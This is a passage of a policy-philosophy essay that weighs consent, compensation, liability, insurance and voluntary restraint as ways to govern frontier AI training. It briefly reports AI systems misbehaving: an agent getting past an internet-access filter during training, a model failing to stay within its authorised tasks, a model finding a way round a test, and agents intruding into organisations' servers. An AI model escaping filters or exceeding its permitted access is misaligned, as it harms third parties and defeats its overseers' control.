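Fair imputation helps little here because there may be no wrongdoer. An employer who replaces clerks with software is competing, and Mill would normally leave competition alone. The evidence is also thin. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism and support some of its steps with history, but they do not measure how far the process has gone. They propose ways to measure it, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

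Training runs are also a poor match for the waste in the river, because the harm builds up through society's reliance on AI. A developer could replace workers in every kind of office by running millions of copies of one model, while twenty models that nobody used would replace none. A limit on the number or size of training runs therefore controls reliance only roughly. The state could address the harm more directly by requiring human judges in court or sharing out the income from AI. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution might make citizens dependent on the government just as the government stopped depending on them, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

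Supporters of restricting training can reply that rules made after training may come too late. If AI companies gained enough wealth and influence, legislatures might no longer be able to limit how people used their systems. This is a reason to limit the training of systems that could replace people in most kinds of work, and to apply the limit to every developer. It gives much less reason to stop a training run that would produce one more model of a familiar kind. Even for the most capable systems, a legislature would find it hard to set the limit. Scientists can test whether river water is safe, but nobody yet knows how much reliance on AI would be too much.

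## Could consent, compensation or liability take the place of prior restraint?

A legislature that cannot say how much training is too much might prefer not to set a limit. Developers could instead get the consent of the people they endanger, pay them for the risk, or pay for any damage that results. If one of these methods worked, it would protect third parties without requiring developers to get a license.

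### Who could agree to the risk?

Mill's exemption for "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent" covers a boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in a fair match, because the opponent chose to fight, but it doesn't extend to injuring a spectator, who made no such choice.

Customers can consent to some of the dangers of AI. If a developer warns that its model makes mistakes and an accountancy firm uses it anyway, the firm has accepted the risk of bad figures. The developer doesn't have to know everything that could go wrong, just as someone can warn a man that a bridge is unsafe without knowing when it will collapse. But it must not hide test results, because the customer's consent would then be based on deception. A customer can also accept risks only for himself, not for third parties such as the Australian health agency, where nobody agreed to let an OpenAI agent open its files.

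A developer would be stretching the meaning of consent if it said that the public had accepted the danger of training because an elected legislature chose not to regulate it. Voters who supported the losing side did not agree to the danger, and foreigners had no vote. The legislature may still have good reasons to allow a risky activity, but it would be relying on its own judgement of expediency, not on the agreement of the people exposed.

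Humanity as a whole has no way to consent to advanced AI training. About 2 billion people are under 15, and Mill would not let children make such a choice for themselves. Among the adults, somebody would certainly refuse. Developers therefore can't use consent to take training out of society's jurisdiction. But the lack of consent doesn't show that training is wrong, because a rule requiring everyone's consent would also stop airliners from flying over houses.

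### What the polls measure

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. The headline figure of 64% combines those who said it should not be developed until "proven safe and controllable" with those who said it should never be developed. The first position is compatible with licensing any developer that can meet the test, so the 64% does not measure support for a permanent ban. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute summarised as fast, unregulated development. That wording probably made the status quo less attractive.

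Wording mattered in Britain too. The campaign group ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025, in which 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, 75% favoured prohibiting systems that can escape their environments, and 87% wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe before release. People seem readier to support a rule when the question names a danger than a level of intelligence. Campaigners paid for both surveys, but Gallup found a similar preference in 2025, when 80% of the Americans it surveyed wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

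These polls ask what the law should be, not whether respondents accept a danger to themselves. If 70 of the 100 people living beside the powder shed vote to keep it because it provides jobs, the other 30 still have not consented to the danger. If all 100 vote to close a harmless chess club, that gives the town no authority over it. A majority cannot accept a risk for the minority, and its dislike of an activity does not make the activity harmful. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes strong public buy-in a condition but does not specify which kind of public agreement would meet it.

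Polls still have some use in Mill's framework. They make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has silently accepted the risk. They also help in judging whether a law is expedient, because a popular law is easier to enforce.

### Nozick on paying for the risk

Developers who can't get consent in advance might pay compensation instead. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) treated each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. He asked why we ever prohibit crossing it if the person who crosses pays full compensation.

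One of his answers is that full compensation leaves the whole benefit of an exchange with the person who pays it. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1,000 to run a test on a stranger's server, and the owner would accept as little as $100. If they bargained, they might settle on $500. If the developer instead uses the server without asking and pays full compensation afterwards, the owner gets $100, just enough to leave her no worse off, and the developer gains $900.

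Another answer is that some acts frighten people even when victims are promised compensation. Most people would not spend a month worrying that somebody might take their car if they knew they would be fully paid for the loss. They would worry if a man said he might break their arm, even if he promised to pay them. People whose arms were never broken would be frightened too, and nobody would pay them. Nozick therefore treats acts that cause this kind of fear as public wrongs, which a community may forbid even when the person who does them is willing to pay. He adds that some injuries may be beyond compensation.

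He also rejects the opposite rule, which would prohibit every crossing without prior consent. Sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance, or finding him would cost more than the activity is worth. A risk may cross no boundary in the end. Nozick considers three ways of dealing with one:

- Forbid the risky act and punish it, even if nobody gets hurt.
- Allow it if the person who does it compensates those who are actually hurt.
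- Allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk.

He finds no principled way to say how large a risk must be before it violates a right. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates a right, and a cut-off for expected harm low enough to cover the penny would also forbid almost any risk of death. The rights-based liberal therefore has as much trouble with small probabilities as Mill has with the word "definite", and can't appeal to expediency as easily as Mill can.

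Nozick also argues that a community should sometimes compensate the people it restrains. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If his neighbours forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick thinks they should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary activity and losing it seriously disadvantages him. In Nozick's view, they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process.

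A developer planning a record-breaking training run is more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Few people do such runs, and a company can usually carry on some business without them. If a badly drafted law stopped a small research group's harmless experiments, the group's complaint would be closer to the epileptic's. Nozick's reasons against relying on compensation are unusually strong for the largest runs, because many people fear the worst outcome and no payment could make up for it. A legislature would still need to determine whether a particular run is dangerous enough to forbid.

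### Wronged without being harmed

Under Mill's principle, anyone who wants the state to intervene has to point to a harm. Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that this leaves out an important class of wrongs. He imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. The stranger brings his own sheets and leaves everything clean, so you may never find out. By any ordinary standard he has not harmed you, but most liberals think the law should forbid what he did.

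Ripstein would replace the harm principle with the sovereignty principle, which takes up Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his body and mind. Under it, each person is entitled to decide how to use what is his, and the state may use its power to protect that independence. Someone who naps in your bed does wrong because he uses it for his purposes without asking.

The sovereignty principle accounts for some of the intrusions of 2026 better than Mill's harm principle does. An agent that enters a company's server, copies nothing and leaves has still used the server without permission. Under the sovereignty principle that entry is already a wrong, while under the harm principle a lawyer would have to look for damage, such as the cost of checking the system afterwards.

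The sovereignty principle adds less to the case for controlling a training run that only might lead to disaster. If the run ends safely, the developer hasn't used or damaged anything that belongs to anyone else. A supporter of licensing could reply that the developer gambled with other people's lives without permission, which is a reasonable description of a very large risk. But every driver gambles with the lives of pedestrians, so Ripstein's supporter faces Nozick's problem of how much risk to allow.

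### Apocalypse insurance

Nozick thought the fairest method would be to pay everyone exposed to a risk, but that the paperwork could be enormous. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a version for AI called "apocalypse insurance". He argues that a company that profits from a gamble while others bear the losses is in effect stealing from them. Ordinary insurance can't correct this when the risk is extinction, because an insurer has no reason to fear claims if everyone is dead. Soares would therefore have developers pay people now in return for being allowed to endanger them.

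An example shows how much depends on the probability. Suppose each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess small reductions in the risk of death.

- A 1% risk to 8 billion people: 0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million = $800 trillion, or $100,000 each.
- A one-in-a-million risk: 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion, or $10 each.

The first sum is several times the world's annual output, so requiring payment would amount to a prohibition. The largest companies could pay the second. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic may sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Even if it gave up everything it had, a company worth that much could pay for a risk of at most 1 in 40,000.

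The $10 million figure is probably also too low for large risks. Someone who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death would not normally accept $10 million for certain death. At some level of risk, many people would refuse any price, and a scheme that required everyone's agreement would fail if even one person refused.

Soares suggests that developers could pay partly with a share of the value their systems create. Some readers of his proposal objected that a developer could promise humanity a larger share of an imaginary future fortune and carry on as before. Others objected that nobody can set the premium without an agreed probability of harm. Whoever chose that number would have as much power over developers as a licensing authority, since a small change in the estimate could bankrupt a company or let it proceed.

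Soares presents the scheme as a point of principle, to show that someone who believes in free markets can consistently object to AI development. He doesn't think the world could organise the payments, so in practice he supports an international shutdown enforced by states.

### Is it aggression to deploy general AI?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an online essay from 2023, argues that payment is not enough. A person may stake his own life on a bet, it says, but not yours, even if he offers you part of the winnings. It compares developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a surgeon who drugs a short-sighted stranger in an alley and corrects his eyesight. Even if the operation goes well, the surgeon has taken away the patient's choice.

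The essay then argues that building an AI that obeyed its creator perfectly could also be a hostile act, because the AI might impose the creator's values on billions of people who reject them. For Mill, a system that lets its owner rule other people plainly harms them, because they lose their liberty. But if the system only makes a traditional way of life less popular, the people who cherish that way of life are disappointed, and Mill would not let them use force to prevent that.

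One reader replied that the argument would also condemn industrialisation, which changed the world for people who had no say in it and made most of their descendants better off. This answers the second complaint well, but it is weaker against the first because early factory owners did not risk killing everyone alive.

Many libertarians have a narrower objection, which is that force is justified only against aggression, meaning an attack on someone's person or property or the threat of one. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the American economist Murray Rothbard required such a threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct". He feared that governments could otherwise use vague future dangers to excuse any tyranny. Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, accepts the risks of aircraft and nuclear power on similar grounds. On this view, unlike a man who points a pistol at you, a developer who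 might accidentally cause a disaster is not an aggressor.

Rothbard's test would let the state do much less than Mill's, since Mill accepts a probability of damage as a reason for society to act. Rothbard's test also gives an odd result for the powder shed. The owner threatens nobody, so his neighbours would apparently have to wait until the danger was immediate, when they could do little except flee. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised the non-aggression principle for this all-or-nothing treatment of risk. Rothbard's worry about abuse is still a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify treating a large accidental danger as if it concerned nobody else.

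### When lawsuits work better than permission

Liability, a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, restrains a developer less than a licence does. No official has to approve its plans, and a developer that harms nobody pays nothing. If fear of being sued made developers take enough care, Mill would have little reason to want a licence too.

The American economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better. Liability works well when the person creating the risk understands it better than officials do, because he can then choose the cheapest precautions. It works badly when he couldn't pay for the harm, or when his victims might never sue him. The fourth condition, administrative cost, favours liability because courts act only after an injury, whereas a regulator has to supervise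 everyone, including those who would never have caused one.

The second condition matters even if the developer is entirely rational. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms that can't pay in full what a court orders. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $3 billion would halve that chance. Society's expected saving would be 0.5% of $2 trillion, or $10 billion, which is well above the cost of the precaution. But the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion, so its own expected saving is only 0.5% of that, or $500 million. If it cares only about money, it won't buy the precaution.

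Shavell's conditions give different answers for different harms:

| Condition | Cyber intrusion | Pandemic | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | Mostly the developer | The developer knows the model; government specialists may know more about the pathogens | Nobody reliably |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Not for a severe pandemic | No |
| Can it escape suit? | Sometimes, if victims don't notice | Often, if investigators can't trace the attack to a model | Yes; no claimant or court would remain |
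| What does it cost to administer? | Little, if intrusions are rare | A great deal, with millions of possible claims | Lawsuits would cost nothing and achieve nothing |

Liability suits cyber intrusions best because a developer knows more than any official about how it isolates its models and can generally afford to repair the damage. But liability depends on detection. Some of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, and a less honest developer might not have disclosed them. A duty to report incidents would make lawsuits more effective without requiring developers to get permission before training.

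A pandemic is much harder to deal with this way. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, the victims would have to prove which model he used and that he could not have succeeded without it. Some would also find that only the terrorist was legally liable.

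Liability gives almost no protection against extinction. Developers would die too, and most of them presumably want to live. That already gives them a reason to avoid extinction, and the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to it.

Liability and regulation can also work together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell considers a regulator that doesn't know enough about the risk and an injurer that may escape suit or be unable to pay. In that situation, either method may be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one. For example, a regulator could require every developer to isolate its models during training, and liability would give developers a reason to deal with any further dangers they knew of.

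### Proposals for AI liability

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued developers in November 2025, alleging that the developers' chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. These cases concern people who used the product, so the developers may argue that these users accepted some risk. Third parties have a stronger moral claim because they had no such choice, but they may find it harder to prove who caused their injury.

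The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Under either measure, a disaster could still cause more damage than the developer can pay for.

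The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing those larger dangers by increasing the damages for smaller accidents. Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Each has an expected cost of $1 million, but the developer could never pay for the second. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would expect to pay 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, which covers both. The method depends on the two dangers being connected, because the developer never pays if the disaster comes without a smaller accident before it. A court would also have to estimate the probability of the disaster, which experts dispute.

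### Would compulsory insurance fill the gap?

A developer may not have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes, so a state can require it to buy insurance. The insurer then has a financial reason to monitor the developer. LawAI, a research organisation on law and AI, points to car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor how people drive. Fewer accidents reduce insurers' losses on existing policies and let them attract customers with lower premiums. An AI insurer could similarly charge more to a developer with weak isolation, or refuse to cover it.

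Insurance can also make people more careless, because someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm despite this effect. He expects them to do most good with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because a company's customers won't punish it for those as they would for a bad product. He thinks AI developers take too little care, for reasons that include competition for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue.

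Trout doesn't think a broad insurance requirement would help much. He recommends a narrow one for catastrophic risks, which would encourage the few leading developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Each would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would want to know how the others were managing the danger. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would then still bear the loss. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

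The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout reports that some insurers have funded safety research and enforced private safety codes. Critics cite others that underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, drew a pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Their comparison is close because cyberattacks, like AI, change quickly, and insurers can learn little about new dangers from old claims.

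AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for losses that ordinary insurers won't cover. Investors earn interest on the bonds but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in more capital, and a developer with poor safety standards would have to offer higher interest. For human extinction, however, a bond has the same defect as an insurance policy, because investors who would be dead have no reason to demand a higher return for that risk.

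Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has combined compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry must pay. Each American reactor site now carries about $500 million of cover, and if that runs out, all the operators contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to about $16 billion. Although most companies could not pay nearly that much alone, a severe pandemic would cost far more. Congress also kept the licence requirement, so insurance did not replace prior restraint even in the industry that supporters of AI insurance most often cite.

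After six technology companies signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House in September 2026, an opinion article in Common Dreams argued that AI needs the same combination. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, a privilege that makes sense if someone can pay for the harm their company does. Since nobody can pay for an existential disaster, the article called for a federal licence as well as insurance, and for executives to be personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care. Personal liability would give executives a strong reason to listen to their safety staff, but it would not solve the problem of payment, since an executive has much less money than her company.

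A strict insurance requirement can become a form of prior restraint. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Almost every major oil port requires ships to have liability insurance, so when the tankers lost their cover they could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. If a law forbade training without insurance and no insurer would sell a policy, developers would be banned from training even though no legislature had voted for a ban. A licensing authority would at least have to give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court, whereas an insurer can usually refuse without explanation.

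## Would developers act better if left to their own judgement?

A developer could object to licences, lawsuits and compulsory insurance on the ground that it takes more care when nobody forces it to. Mill's first reason for leaving harmful conduct alone allows for this possibility. Two leading developers halted training or held back models in 2026, so there is now some evidence for testing the claim.

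### What Mill's first exception requires

Mill's exception covers "a kind of case" in which a person is "on the whole" likely to act better when left to his own discretion. It therefore applies to types of decision, and a developer doesn't qualify merely because its current chief executive is careful. The phrase "on the whole" allows for some failures, so a few accidents among uncontrolled developers don't defeat the exception if control would have led to more.

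Mill compares discretion with control "in any way in which society have it in their power to control him", so his test is demanding for developers as well as for supporters of regulation. A developer cannot meet it just by proving that one bill is clumsy, because another feasible rule might still improve its conduct. It must also compare that rule with the discretion it exercises under pressure from investors and rivals, not with how it would behave if it had all the time and money it wanted.

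The exception can hold for one part of an activity and fail for another. Patients would die if a law told surgeons where to cut, because surgeons can see things the legislature can't, but a law requiring sterile instruments reduces deaths. Similarly, a developer may be the best judge of which algorithm to use but not of whether its isolation is good enough to protect strangers.

Mill demands that an unsupervised person judge himself "all the more rigidly". A developer that met this demand would hold itself to a stricter standard than the law would have set. One way to test whether a company does this is to compare what it requires of itself with what it thinks the law should require of everyone.

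### The case for discretion

Developers know their systems better than anyone else. They have the records of the training run, they can repeat an experiment, and their staff are usually the first to see a model do something odd. An official writing rules from outside may require the wrong test, and engineers will then spend their time passing it instead of investigating what worries them.

Rules also go out of date quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, complains that many American bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not cover the next models. A company, by contrast, can change a test the day after it learns that a model has found a way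 round it. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, quotes Amodei's conclusion that companies should voluntarily set standards together while legislators work on laws.

These are good reasons to let developers choose their technical methods, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether to go ahead at all. That decision depends partly on how much danger other people should have to bear, and developers have no special knowledge of that. A government can also learn more by sending experts into the company.

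The state isn't always slow, either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those controls restricted access to finished models, so they don't prove that officials could supervise training equally well.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

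OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. (Inference means running a trained model.) OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) describes the September pause as a real competitive sacrifice, made without knowing what standards the company's rivals were using.

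Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests.

Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training for several weeks in its riskier environments, which are simulated settings where a model learns by attempting tasks. In November it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

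The delays were expensive and no law required either company to get permission before it resumed, so the delays are evidence for leaving developers to their own judgement. The November delay is the strongest example because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. He says Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (a model's behaviour fitting human values) before training the next generation.

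OpenAI's pauses are more ambiguous because they followed failures, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue. The restart of its largest run and the September escape were only 23 days apart. That doesn't prove the restart was a mistake, since OpenAI caught the escape and stopped the run involved. But nobody outside the company had the power to require more safeguards before training resumed.

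Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from the model's release, but not from anything it might do inside OpenAI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some of them want to stop training new ones. A company can therefore hold back a release while the danger from its internal models grows.

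### Promises that a company can change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company's safeguards should keep up with its models' abilities. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which has been in effect since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps instead of the pledge.

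This is close to the opposite of what Mill asks of conscience. An unsafe model endangers people just as much whether its developer is a year ahead of its rivals or a week behind them. Anthropic still exercised restraint after dropping the pledge, delaying a training run nine months later. But dropping it showed that third parties can't rely on a promise the company is free to rewrite.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it provides no penalty for a company that breaks it. VandeHei and Allen found in early December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. It is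 too early to know whether the companies will keep their word.

Some former employees think leaving developers to their own judgement has already failed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, accused AI companies of racing to build machines much smarter than humans while underinvesting in safety. His criticism covered the whole industry, but his inside experience was of one company.

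### Why neither developer slows down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among developers that AI may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

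Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must either slow down or race. The invented numbers in this table show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This happens even if neither developer is greedy or wrong about the danger.

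Now suppose the state imposes a fine worth 2 on anyone who races. Racing against a slow rival now yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from going slow, and racing against a fast one yields 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from going slow. Both developers slow down, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 1. Any fine greater than 1 has this effect, provided the state can detect racing.

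The developers might both slow down without a fine if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose B slows down until A races, then races in every later round. If A races first, it gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. If each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another, A can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later rounds. A therefore does better by slowing down when 2*p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which is true when *p* is greater than one-third.

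Fear of retaliation can keep developers restrained only if each can see what the other is doing, which is one reason to put outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also fail if a single round could settle the race, because a developer that expected its next model to be so good at AI research that no rival could catch up would have little reason to fear retaliation. Voluntary restraint would then be least reliable at the stage when many people think it is most important.

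The table is too pessimistic about short pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without waiting for a law. A short pause gives up only part of a lead, and a developer has its own reasons to avoid an accident. But the developer's loss grows quickly with the length of the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

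Competition can also reward safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

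The results so far are mixed. In the AI newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the two promises but reports that neither company has let its evaluators see everything an employee could, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. Companies seem most likely to copy safety measures that require little sacrifice, and a long slowdown requires a great deal.

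### Mill's nine-hour day

Mill discussed a problem with the same structure in *Principles of Political Economy*. He supposed that factory workers would all benefit from working nine hours a day instead of ten, because they would earn as much, or nearly as much. If they all knew this, a law limiting hours might seem unnecessary.

But a worker who insisted on nine hours while everyone else worked ten would lose his job or a tenth of his wages. If nearly everyone else worked nine, he could work ten and earn an extra hour's pay on top of the improved wage. So he would do better to work ten hours whatever the others did. Mill would have preferred a custom of shorter hours that left people free to work longer, but he thought it would probably collapse, since "what some did from choice, others would soon be obliged to do from necessity".

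Mill argued that in such a case the law gives effect to people's judgement of their own interest, rather than overruling it, by assuring each of them that the others will keep to the agreement. He thought that laws against robbery exist mainly for the same reason. Everyone gains if nobody steals, but no one gains by being the only person who doesn't. He discussed a nine-hour law only as a possibility, and said he would not recommend one in the circumstances of his time.

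A developer that wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, is in the position of Mill's worker. A law that slowed all of them would restrict the developer but also give it the result it wanted. State control is therefore only partly opposed to the developer's free judgement, because the developer can't act on that judgement without the law.

Mill's workers would have shortened their hours for their own benefit, whereas the main reason to slow down AI is to protect third parties. His example also depends on the workers generally agreeing. A law that bound every developer would overrule any that sincerely thought the danger exaggerated, and the example doesn't justify that. Legislators would have to rely on the harm principle itself and show that the developer's training run created a definite risk to others.

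### What developers have asked for

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone, but did not ask for a pause.

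The signatories resemble workers who want a way to make a binding agreement but haven't yet settled on a nine-hour day. Their statement also bears on Mill's exception, because they think the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole industry. If they are right, that control isn't yet in society's power, and leaving developers to their own discretion may be better than anything a government could do about the pace today, though the exception would lapse once governments had the tools.

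Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some useful coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asks whether American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might block such coordination. If it did, the companies would be worse placed than Mill's workers, because they could not lawfully make even a voluntary agreement.

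By the end of November, Amodei wanted legislation. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases, and said that only a legal mandate could ensure everyone complied. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. At least for the most dangerous decisions, neither company is claiming Mill's first exception, that developers would act better if left to their own judgement.

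Amodei suggested that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period will be 14 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company may have a good reason for the difference, since it could lose its lead if it waited three months and its competitors did not. But Mill expected an unsupervised person to be stricter with himself than the law would be, and Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggested.

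### Are the leading companies trying to shut out rivals?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many firms that build small custom models can't.

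For example, if audits and risk reports cost $30 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 60%. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, including nearly all makers of small custom models, but a newcomer trying to build its first frontier model would still face the full cost before it had many customers. Safety advocates also reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small models can be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

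Other critics suspect the companies of wanting too little regulation. Ramos, writing about the September essay, thought Amodei's proposals might be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation, and objected to leaving decisions to a body the industry controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei's later request for binding law partly answers Ramos's objections, though it gives Sacks more to object to. He made it after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, so it can't have been meant to promote the sale.

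A company that leads the race can still gain from rules that slow everyone equally, because they preserve its lead. But a limit that applied only to models more capable than any yet built would restrain the leaders first and give the others time to catch up. Requiring a costly licence for every developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model would do more to protect the leaders from new competitors.

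The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their proposals, but not to reject them. The workers in Mill's example would have gained from the nine-hour law they wanted, and that didn't make it a bad law. A legislature can ask people with no stake in the industry to write the standards, and can pay for the tests if newcomers can meet a standard but can't afford to prove it.

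## When would control cause more harm than it prevents?

Even disinterested experts can write a law that does more damage than the activity it controls. Mill's second ground for leaving harmful conduct alone covers such laws. He applies it to the "attempt" to exercise control, so the damage a law does counts against it even if the law fails. For example, police who raid a hundred innocent homes and find no thief frighten a hundred households without preventing any theft.

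### Five quantities

For a danger such as loss of control, the comparison can take the form of an inequality. A restriction passes Mill's test when

e × p × L > D + A

- *p* is the chance of disaster if the state does nothing.
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens.
- *e* is the share of the risk that the restriction removes.
- *D* is the value of the benefits it delays or prevents.
- *A* is the damage that the power itself does, through abuse, intrusive inspection and the loss of liberty that Mill counts as an evil in every restraint.

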